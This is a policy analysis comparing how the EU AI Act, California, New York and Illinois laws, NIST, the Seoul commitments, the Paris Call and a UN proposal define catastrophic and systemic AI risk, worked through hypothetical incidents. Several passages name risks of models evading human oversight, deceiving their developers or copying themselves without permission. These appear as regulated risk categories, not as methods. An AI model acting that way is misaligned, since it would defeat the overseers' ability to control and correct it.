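| Risk | The effect of uncertainty on objectives | A composite measure of an event's probability and the size of its consequences |

Suppose a company's chatbot has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaking the medical details of 2 million people. The company's only relevant objective is profit, and it expects a leak to cost it $5 million in fines and claims. Using ISO's definition, it could record an expected loss of $5,000 a year. An analyst using NIST's definition would also count the harm to the people affected. At $100 each, that harm comes to $200 million, or an expected loss of $200,000 a year, 40 times as much. The two figures could be much closer if the company had made its users' privacy an objective, but a regulator can't determine from the crosswalk whether it did.

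### The Hiroshima code

The G7 countries and the EU published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI on October 30, 2023, after negotiations called the Hiroshima process. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 the same day. The code lists dangers ranging from weapons to discrimination, and the EU later used much of that list in Recital 110 of the AI Act.

This was the closest the EU and the United States had come to a common list of serious AI risks, but the full list never became US federal law. The code doesn't define "advanced" with a compute threshold or a test. Under the code, companies should not deploy systems that pose "substantial" risks to safety, security or human rights, but they decide for themselves what is substantial.

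The G7 later launched a reporting framework, also voluntary, in which companies describe how they apply the code. The OECD expects the results to make companies' risk measures easier to compare. One of the first questions is how the company defines and classifies AI risks. The answers give researchers a record of how these definitions differ, but each company still writes its own.

### The Seoul commitments and the missing thresholds

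Governments and companies came closer to a common limit at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 20 signatories and places the commitments among the lightest-touch frameworks it examined.

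The commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. This is close to the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities and open to the same "moving target" objection. The companies did not agree on a common meaning for "severe" or "intolerable". Each company chose its own thresholds, though it was supposed to take advice from its home government where appropriate.

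The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that gave two examples of AI capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help a non-state group to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. California's definition of catastrophic risk later included both, in different words. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement.

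The ministers also planned to develop proposals for shared thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without any. Its organisers had renamed it the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement. CSIS sees the new name as part of a wider move away from safety, and notes that India called the 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

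The change of political mood probably wasn't the only obstacle. Turning "meaningfully help" into a threshold would have required more of governments than agreeing on the examples did. They would have had to choose a test, decide who should take it and say how large an improvement was too large. They would also have had to accept that the result might one day count against a company from their own country.

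CSIS finds the same pattern in a wider comparison of nine frameworks. All nine include four measures: a developer should have a safety framework, publish it, assess its models' risks and reduce them. They differ on which companies and models to cover, which risks to include and how much harm counts as catastrophic. CSIS calls the four measures "an emerging global baseline", but this overstates the evidence, because six of the nine frameworks are bills from American states and some of their drafters copied from each other. The other frameworks include the EU's code of practice and the Seoul commitments, which were written by quite different groups. Even so, those two also have more in common on procedure than on harm.

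### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Two international texts may use the term "systemic risk" to mean different things. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI summit in 2023, summarises the research on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the experts who write it. The first full edition, from January 2025, divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the February 2026 edition keeps these categories.

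| Danger | EU code of practice | International AI Safety Report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Systemic | Malicious use |
| Cyberattacks | Systemic | Malicious use |
| Manipulation | Systemic | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Systemic | Malfunction |
| Effects on jobs | Systemic only if it meets the EU's definition | Systemic |
| Loss of human autonomy | Systemic only if it meets the EU's definition | Systemic |

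None of the four risks that the EU code requires companies to treat as systemic is in the Report's systemic category, because the two texts use different criteria. The Report sorts risks by whether the harm arises from someone misusing a model, from the model failing, or from many people using it much as intended and changing society in the process. The EU's definition depends on the capabilities behind a risk and the risk's effect on the market.

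Each classification works for its own purpose, but combining them is dangerous. If another country copied the EU's duty to mitigate "systemic risks" and took the definition of the term from the Report, developers would have to assess how their models affect employment, but not whether the models could help someone make a pathogen.

The country's developers would also have had to follow changes in the Report. In 2025 its systemic category had six sections, including ones on the environment and copyright. The 2026 edition has only two, on the labour market and human autonomy. This may only reflect a decision to cover fewer subjects in depth. Experts are free to make that choice in a scientific review, but if a law depended on the list, the change would have altered companies' duties within about a year.

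### China and South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, including its references to autonomy, adaptiveness and outputs that influence real or virtual environments. The Act's main category for dangerous uses, "high-impact AI", covers AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. The term is easily confused with the EU's "high-impact capabilities", which has a different meaning.

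For example, a small program that screens loan applicants can be "high-impact AI" in South Korea, however little computing power its developer used. In the EU it would probably be a high-risk system, but its underlying model would fall far short of "high-impact capabilities". A bank that treated the two "high-impact" terms as equivalent would consult the wrong chapter of the AI Act.

South Korea has separate rules for the most powerful systems. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and a decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. The law has no equivalent of California's minimum of 50 casualties. South Korea and California could therefore regulate many of the same systems while asking developers to look for different harms.

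In September 2025, a Chinese national standards committee and other bodies published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which is guidance, not law. It separates risks inherent in the technology from those that arise when people apply it, and adds a third group for wider consequences, such as effects on employment. That third group is closer to the International AI Safety Report's category of systemic risks than to the EU's definition of systemic risk. The framework also warns that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of AI.

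The Chinese framework grades risk by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely they use it. EU law also takes account of capability and reach, although the Commission applies them to models and the Chinese framework applies them mainly to applications. California's definition leaves out reach. Chinese and European officials might therefore find it easier to discuss a widely used model whose failure would disrupt many businesses with each other than with Californian officials. All three jurisdictions already name much the same dangers from weapons and loss of control.

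### Agreeing on measurement first

One group of governments has worked on tests instead of definitions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American member, NIST's centre, has also dropped "safety" from its name.

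At the first meeting, the members agreed that a good risk assessment should, among other things, be transparent, cover the relevant risks and be reproducible by others. NIST reports that the network has since published a list of key practices and open questions about measurement, and that the British and American institutes worked together in both 2024 and mid-2026. Their cooperation has continued despite a change of US president and a good deal of American hostility to foreign AI rules.

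It may have survived because governments can use the same measurement without agreeing on limits. Police in France and Hungary, for example, can measure a driver's blood alcohol in the same units, although France generally allows up to half a gram per litre and Hungary allows none. Likewise, if two institutes ran the same test and found that a model raised novices' success at a dangerous task from 5% to 10%, one government could accept the increase while another restricted the model.

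Blood alcohol, however, is a single quantity that chemists know how to measure, whereas the result of an uplift study depends on how evaluators set it up. Some of the disagreement over definitions therefore becomes disagreement over how to design the tests. Shared tests are also less useful for slow or diffuse harms. An institute can check in an afternoon whether a model will write a working cyberattack, but the model's effect on employment depends on thousands of companies and may take years to appear.

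### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. The framework would focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and weapons, and on risks from autonomous or misaligned models, including loss of control. The EU's code names the same risks but also includes manipulation.

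In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold test methods and results. They see value in aligning how they classify incidents, and they name the international network as a body that can help make test results comparable.

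The Call uses "systemic risks" twice without defining it. It first proposes alert systems to stop "cascading systemic risks", which sounds like the financial meaning of the term. It then says whistleblowers should be able to "raise concerns about systemic risks" without retaliation. The meaning matters more here, because an engineer in Canada who believes a model could help make a nerve agent would be reporting a systemic risk in the EU's sense, but malicious use in the Report's. The Call probably isn't meant to exclude such a warning, but a government that copied the phrase into a whistleblower law would have to state that the law covers it.

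Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the Call sets no shared risk limits. The companies promise instead to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised. A company could therefore keep its promise while following a strict standard in one country and a loose one in another. Developers also agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the Call doesn't specify who decides when that is.

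The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as signatories on the first day. The Dutch copy, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The wording also changed slightly. The Canadian copy names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent, while the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list.

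According to Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by November 23. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc reported on the Call, although the US Treasury Secretary had joined the discussion. Without the United States and China, which lead in frontier AI, a common framework would cover some of the most important developers only if the developers themselves signed.

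Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles to gain access to markets. If a government made this diplomatic text a condition of market access, companies would need to know exactly what "systemic risks" and "proportionate" required of them. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). A request from G20 leaders led to the common definition of systemic risk in finance in 2009, and unlike the signatories of the Paris Call, the G20 includes both the United States and China.

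### The UN's request for a common framework

At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on November 23, two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all member states to work on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that lack the means to take part. NIST's framework has almost the same name but no outside oversight.

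Guterres called on governments to "begin discussions" and to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He did not propose a definition of catastrophic or systemic risk, or a level of risk that no country should accept. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These baselines could become shared limits, but he left their content to governments.

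Guterres's proposal called for comparable evaluations and consistent terms, though he accepted that no single approach to AI risk would suit every country, according to a Chinese-language report (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*). These positions are compatible, because countries could define "loss of control" or "serious incident" in the same way and still attach different duties to them, much as they have done with the OECD's definition of an AI system.

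The UN has an advantage over the G7, the Seoul summit and the Paris Call because every country belongs to it. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, and Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. Many of them will use advanced models but have no developers of their own, so they have reason to want definitions based on harm to users and societies, including harm in languages that developers rarely test.

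Wide membership also makes precise agreement harder. The July meeting was not intended to produce a treaty, according to GDN Online. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that the UN's scientific panel had warned a month earlier that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", but governments can endorse that warning without agreeing on how many deaths would count as catastrophic. A common glossary and incident reporting form look achievable within a year. A common threshold would require the United States and China to accept a limit on their own companies, and neither has signed even the Paris Call, which contains no such limit. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.

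## One model and one incident under several definitions

The lack of a common threshold makes little difference in the clearest cases. If a flagship model helps someone kill hundreds of people with a biological weapon, EU law and the state laws all cover both the model and the incident. The laws differ on mid-sized models, incidents with a dozen casualties and harm to elections.

| Text | Term | Compute test | Minimum harm | Listed harms | Who decides |
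|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Systemic risk | Presumption above 10^25 operations | "Significant" impact, with no figure | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation, plus any others the provider identifies | The provider, then the Commission |
| Laws of California, New York and Illinois | Catastrophic risk | Above 10^26 operations | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and certain crimes; evading control | The developer, then state officials and courts |
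| US executive order of June 2026 | Covered frontier model | None | None published | Cyber operations only | The director of the NSA |
| NIST's AI RMF (voluntary) | Risk | None | None | Examples only | Each organisation |

CSIS compared nine frameworks and concluded that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. Four hypothetical cases test that conclusion, all set in 2027, after the New York and Illinois laws take effect. The companies in the first three cases have revenue above $500 million and have signed the EU's code.

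### A model between two compute thresholds

Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations. That is four times the EU's threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. It must also meet the heavier duties, including assessing the code's four named risks, unless the Commission accepts that the model presents no systemic risk.

In California, New York and Illinois, the same figure is 40% of the threshold. The model isn't a frontier model there, so the company doesn't have to assess or publish anything for it.

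Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted about fifteen models between the two thresholds in May 2026, and only three above 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Both counts are probably too low, because leading developers rarely disclose their training compute and Epoch can't estimate it for every model.

Suppose someone uses the model to make a nerve agent and kills 80 people in Los Angeles. The EU's definition of a serious incident doesn't specify where a death must occur, so the company arguably has ten days to tell the AI Office. It has no duty to tell California, although the death toll is well above the state's threshold of 50. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents involving smaller models, according to the text in AGORA's archive. The police would investigate the attack, but they might not learn what the model had contributed.

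The EU and California also count compute differently. Suppose another company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data for it. The EU counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California's statute doesn't mention synthetic data, so the total there could be above or below the state's 10^26 threshold.

### Twelve injuries and $400 million in damage

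In the second case, criminals use a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations to write ransomware that shuts down hospitals in France and New York. Delayed treatment seriously injures 12 patients, and the damage comes to $400 million. The criminals direct every step of the attack.

The model exceeds every published compute threshold, which leaves only whether the developer has to report the attack. The EU deadlines below come from the code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025), and New York's come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). CSIS gives Illinois a 15-day deadline, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) sets the deadline at 72 hours.

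| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Starting point | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | Developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
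| If death or serious injury is imminent | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Follow-up | At least every four weeks until resolved, then a final report | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Under the EU definition that DLA Piper (2025) quotes, serious harm to one person's health counts as a serious incident. The code gives signatories 15 days to report serious harm to health and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline drops to two days if the attack caused a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. If the hospitals reopened after three weeks, lawyers could argue about whether the disruption was irreversible, so a cautious company would report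 within two days.

Causation is also uncertain. Under the Act's definition, an AI system can lead to the harm "directly or indirectly", whereas in the European Union's Recital 115 the development or use of the model "causes" the incident. If the criminals could have written the same ransomware without the model by working another week, it isn't clear that the model caused the incident. The code requires only a reasonable suspicion of a causal link for an incident to be reportable.

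The state laws have four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack probably fits none of them:

- **Unauthorised access to the model's weights, causing death or injury.** The criminals used an ordinary account.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises.** The casualties and damage are too low, and people directed the attack. A lawyer might argue that a larger foreseeable risk had partly materialised, but the wording gives little support for this.
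- **Loss of control that causes death or injury.** The model did what its users asked.
- **Deception of the developer.** The model deceived nobody at the company.

The developer would therefore have to report the incident to the EU but not to the three states. Gluck's chart of the state laws could mislead a company here, because it adds "loss of property", which isn't in the enacted text, to California's third kind of incident. If a model escaped control and destroyed $400 million of property without hurting anyone, a company relying on the chart would report an incident that this clause doesn't cover.

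The states' rules would apply if the criminals had stolen the model's weights and run their own copy. That would be the first kind of critical safety incident, which has no minimum of 50 casualties, so 12 injuries would be more than enough. If the developer connected the theft to the injuries on Monday, March 1, it would have to report to New York and to two offices in Illinois by Thursday. The EU's five-day deadline for stolen weights would fall on Saturday, and California's deadline would be March 16.

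The dates could be further apart if the developer only suspects the connection on March 1 and confirms it on March 20. New York's 72 hours start with a reasonable belief, but California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, which could mean March 20. The first report would then be due on March 4 and the last on April 4.

A company can comply with all of these duties by reporting early, but its reports may conflict with each other because it knows less on March 4 than on April 4. All three states let developers amend a report. In the EU, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

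All three states would let a federal reporting rule replace their own, but on different terms. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept the federal rule only if it also matched the state's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A federal deadline of 15 days, as in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, would match California's but be much longer than New York's and Illinois's.

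### Three million misled voters

In the third case, a political group uses a frontier model to send personalised lies to three million voters before a national election in an EU country. Nobody is hurt and no property is damaged.

The developer should have considered this danger before release, because harmful manipulation is one of the code's four named risks. It is less clear whether the developer has to report the incident afterwards, because the only part of the EU's definition of a serious incident that seems to fit is an infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A lie to a voter isn't always such an infringement, and the definition doesn't specify whether a court or regulator has to establish the infringement before the incident counts as serious.

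The case would be clearer if the group had unlawfully used data on people's political opinions, since EU data protection law protects a fundamental right. The developer would then have 15 days to report. The misuse of data would trigger the report, even though the manipulation did more damage to the election.

The state laws don't cover the case, however many voters are involved, because manipulation isn't among their three kinds of conduct. If a model tricks people out of money without human oversight, that may count as theft by false pretence, but manipulating voters doesn't, because a vote isn't property. If the same campaign took place in Ohio, the developer would have no duty to report it under any of the three state laws, and probably none under the EU's. Election or privacy laws might punish the group, but they wouldn't necessarily require the developer to reveal how its model had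 contributed.

### A model above a secret threshold

Finally, suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue uses 6 × 10^24 operations to train a model to find software flaws. The start-up asks the US government about the model, and the NSA's director determines that it is a covered frontier model.

The model's training compute is 6% of the state laws' threshold. It is also below the EU's threshold, so the AI Act's presumption doesn't apply. But the Act also covers models whose capabilities match those of the most advanced ones, and it doesn't specify whether matching them in one field is enough. If it is, the start-up should notify the Commission. If a model has to match them generally, a specialised hacking model could escape the heavier duties unless the Commission designated it, and the Commission might not know to look at it.

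California would require a large developer that trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations to publish a summary of its risk assessments. The developer could redact material to protect national security, but would have to describe the redaction as far as security allowed. The EU's code requires a fuller report to the AI Office. It is unknown whether the unpublished federal framework would let the developer mention the NSA's finding in that report.

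On June 12, 2026, ten days after the president signed the order, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, CSIS reports. While such a directive is in force, a European official would presumably need American permission to test a model it covers. Anthropic released a newer Fable model for general use in November.

### Incident counts that don't add up

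Suppose frontier models contribute to 40 incidents in 2027, each of which seriously injures at least one person. In 30 of them, people misuse a model and the harm stays below the states' thresholds. Six involve stolen weights and three involve loss of control. The last is a chemical weapon attack in which a model's expert help contributes to 60 deaths. All 40 could be serious incidents in the EU, but only ten would be critical safety incidents in the states. A researcher who compared the two totals might wrongly conclude that models were four times as dangerous in the EU as in the states.

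Adding the states' totals would cause the opposite error, overcounting. California, New York and Illinois will each publish anonymised, aggregated figures, starting in 2027, 2028 and 2029 respectively. If all three received reports of the same ten incidents, their figures would add up to 30, and outsiders couldn't remove the duplicates without names or case numbers. Officials would be better able to remove them because the laws let them share reports with other agencies.

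The reports also contain different information. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report under the EU's code also covers the chain of events, the people affected, a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. Safety researchers would need the root cause most, because it can show whether two incidents came from the same weakness. The code lets a company put several similar incidents in one report, so even the number of EU reports isn't a reliable count of incidents.

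The EU itself hasn't settled on one format. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) wanted to align incident reporting with the OECD's common framework "wherever possible", but the guidance doesn't cover models with systemic risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission published a separate template based on the code for those models in November 2025.

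### What developers count as severe

Developers also set their own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 400 people and cost $20 billion would fall well short of that but could easily exceed California's thresholds. OpenAI's figures determine when its own policy applies, so to comply with SB 53 it would also have to assess this smaller catastrophe.

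That version of the framework predates both the EU's code and SB 53, so OpenAI couldn't have built it around the code's interpretation of "systemic risk" or California's definition of "catastrophic risk". OpenAI tracked biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and left persuasion to its other policies. It later signed the code, so it also has to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

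Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 fits the European list better, because it includes a capability level for harmful manipulation. But it describes the harm as being of "severe scale" without a number of deaths or dollars, so a reader can't tell whether a risk to 60 people would count. Anthropic separated the legal and voluntary definitions in December 2025, when it published a compliance framework for California's law and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

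CSIS cites Oxford research that found a great deal of alignment between companies' frameworks and the measures in the EU's code. The alignment is mostly in procedures, such as testing a model and protecting its weights. CSIS also cites less favourable evaluations. The best company scored only 34% in a rating of risk management by the non-profit SaferAI.

A company can also restrict a model without using any of these figures. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos in April 2026 because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS notes that no authority could have required this and that another developer might have decided differently. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August.

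### The strictest rule and the narrowest law

No single law is always the strictest. CSIS says the EU gives developers longer to report than most US bills do, but the EU's two-day limit for reporting damage to infrastructure is shorter than New York's 72 hours. A large company with customers everywhere has good reason to follow the strictest rule in each case, since one procedure is easier to run than four. It would have to combine the EU's list of risks and two-day limit with the states' 24-hour rule for imminent danger. It would then send officials many early reports that no law required, and some would be wrong.

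Other companies could aim for the narrowest rule. A developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5% and avoid all three state laws, with hardly any loss in the model's abilities. It could also keep the model out of Europe. Limiting training to 10^26 operations becomes less attractive as models grow, because a company can't stay near the frontier for long at that level.

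California's SB 53, the narrowest law, has also influenced legislators in other states. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" after it passed, as New York's law and a Massachusetts bill moved towards the same text. A Michigan bill instead bases its thresholds on the cost of compute. It covers models that cost more than $5 million to train, if their developer spent over $100 million on training models in a year. That would probably include the model in the first case, but the bill lets developers decide whether to report incidents.

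Illinois, which requires an audit, is the main exception. Its law shows that jurisdictions can share a definition without reducing every other duty to the lowest level.

### In defence of different definitions

The laws also have different purposes. The EU regulates a market and protects fundamental rights in it, California wants warning of disasters without burdening small firms, and the NSA wants to protect government networks from hackers. If California required a report for every serious injury, its Office of Emergency Services would receive cases it has no power to act on. The EU would get no report of the hospital attack if it adopted California's minimum of 50 casualties.

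Variety also lets governments learn from each other. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and their different rules allow comparisons that a single law passed in 2025 would not have. Officials could compare New York's 72-hour reports with California's 15-day reports to see whether the extra time improves accuracy. Illinois's audits could show whether outsiders find problems that Californian developers miss.

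But researchers can compare results only if they know which incidents are the same, and the states' anonymised totals won't show that. The experiments also aren't independent, because, as CSIS points out, much the same companies, academics and campaigners shaped all of these texts. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then helped to lead the drafting of the EU's code. The agreement between the laws is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than if separate groups had reached it independently.

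### Which differences matter in practice

A difference between definitions matters if removing it would change which models a company tests, what it reports or what it releases. By that standard, whether a risk is called "systemic" or "catastrophic" hardly matters when a flagship model might help someone make a pathogen, because the developer can run one trial with novices and use the results in both the EU and California. The difference between California's "approaches" and New York's "handles" is also almost entirely one of wording.

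In Illinois, the company that originally trained a frontier model stops counting as its developer once an unaffiliated company has modified it. California's text has no such exception. If someone removed the safeguards from a downloadable model and the modified model injured people, the original developer would have a clear argument in Illinois that it didn't have to report the incident, but a weaker one in California.

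The different deadlines and forms take up staff time, though CSIS doesn't estimate how much. Governments could reduce this work without changing any definition of risk, such as by accepting one form with a shared case number. The tenfold gap between the compute thresholds is more serious, because it leaves the Los Angeles attack outside California's reporting rules. The missing category for manipulation is also more serious, though the states may have meant to leave manipulation to other laws. The classified threshold is the hardest to assess, because outsiders can't tell how many models it covers.

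## Should a law take its definition from a standards body?

Legislators could close some of these gaps by taking their definitions from a single outside document. No law on advanced models yet does this for systemic or catastrophic risk, but laws on other uses of AI already rely on texts from NIST, ISO, CEN and CENELEC, so there is some experience to judge the idea by.

### Four ways to rely on a standard

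The simplest way for a law to adopt a standards body's definition is to name one edition of the standard. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* requires a state department to write a code of ethics for public bodies that use AI, with guidance that aligns with NIST's "AI RMF 1.0". If NIST publishes a second version, the code must still align with the 2023 text until the legislature amends the statute. Similarly, when a US federal regulation refers to an outside standard, the reference covers only the edition that officials approved. Legislators who name an edition know exactly what they have adopted, but the text can become outdated.

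A law can instead refer to whatever edition is current. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, *Senate Bill 24-205*, dealt with AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. One clause mentions "red teaming", in which testers act as attackers, and says the term means what NIST defines or uses it to mean. The clause gives no date, so if NIST changed its definition, Colorado's law would probably change too, without a vote by the state legislature. Courts in some American states have rejected such open-ended references because they delegate legislative power, especially when they delegate it to a private body.

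The EU's presumption of conformity is looser. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, it can cover the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15, according to the European Commission's request for the standards. The Commission reviews the substance of each standard before publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption applies only after publication.

Article 40 covers the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, but not Article 3(65) or the rules on classification. A harmonised standard could therefore help a company show that it had assessed systemic risks properly, but it could not change the legal definition of systemic risk. The European Union also noted in the Digital Omnibus that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, so signatories of the code on general-purpose models have weaker legal protection than a standard could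 give them.

Finally, a law can offer a defence to companies that follow a named framework. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, passed in 2025, bans a few uses of AI, such as deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, testing or state guidelines. Discovering the violation through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

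Suppose an internal review finds that a manager set up a hiring tool to reject older applicants. The company could avoid a penalty of up to $200,000 if it had followed the Profile. If the company's testers had found the problem instead, it would have had a defence even without following the Profile.

| Form | Example | If the standards body revises its text |
|---|---|---|
| Reference to one edition | Texas's code of ethics for public bodies | The law stays the same until the legislature amends it |
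| Reference to the current edition | "Red teaming" in Colorado's 2024 act | The law probably changes at once |
| Presumption of conformity | Article 40 of the EU AI Act | The new text counts once the Commission cites it |
| Legal defence | Texas's 2025 AI law | The conditions for the defence change at once |

Colorado's 2024 act gave NIST and ISO a larger role than Texas's law did. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with both the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies using AI for important decisions could also show "reasonable care" through a risk programme consistent with the AI RMF.

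The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces these provisions on January 1, 2027, with text that mentions neither NIST nor ISO. The legislature dropped both the duty of reasonable care and the defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Instead, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, companies will generally have 60 days after being notified to fix it. A company that adopted the AI RMF because of Colorado's law may still manage its risks better, but it will no longer get legal credit there for using the framework.

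### Expertise and speed

Supporters of using standards argue first that standards bodies have more expertise than legislatures. Few legislators could design a trial of whether a model helps novices handle a pathogen, whereas NIST's staff are writing guidance on such trials. But a legislature can get expert help without giving up control of its definitions. Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice in nine months, and the AI Act still defines "systemic risk".

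Standards bodies also don't always have the right expertise. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the first European standard written for the AI Act covers quality management for high-risk systems, including documentation and control over a system's life cycle. People who are good at writing such a standard may know little about chemical weapons.

In Europe, standards bodies have been slower than the legislature, contrary to another claim, that a standards body can update its text faster than a legislature can amend a law. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 for AI standards by April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides from the Council of the European Union. Digital Policy Alert reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on July 12, 2026, and that it became applicable on October 14, after the Commission cited it in the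 Official Journal.

That was about 41 months after the request, while the AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to publication. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the drafters started work before the Act was final and had to follow its changes. But most of the standards are still unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft most relevant to systemic risk, reached public enquiry only in May 2026. A Luxembourg government fact sheet on Portail Qualité, which already counts EN 18286 as published, lists 18 published standards and 35 in development.

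EU legislators postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, citing late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The rules for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as lifts moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendment took less than eight months from proposal to adoption.

To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that certain AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry have to wait for the next version of the standard. If a consumer group pointed out a serious gap, companies could be relying on the standard before anyone had fixed it.

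A single agency can work faster than a committee that needs consensus. NIST finished its Generative AI Profile nine months after President Biden asked for it, but it has spent more than sixteen months on the AI RMF revision that President Trump's administration requested. NIST could update a definition quickly, but a legislature that depended on it would have no control over the timing.

### One text for several countries

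A shared standard could save companies from checking one model against several definitions. American companies have promoted the AI RMF partly for this reason. In slides by Schlenoff, IBM recommends the framework as "a means of influencing AI policy alignment" between the United States and its allies. A European legislator might agree that alignment is useful but not want the US government to influence European policy.

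Jurisdictions can also share a definition by copying it. Texas's 2025 law defines an AI system in almost the same words as the OECD does, and New York took its definition of catastrophic risk from California. Each legislature could read the words before voting on them, and nobody else can change them. The disadvantage is that copies can come to differ from the original. The US federal definition of AI no longer matches the OECD's because the OECD revised its text and Congress didn't.

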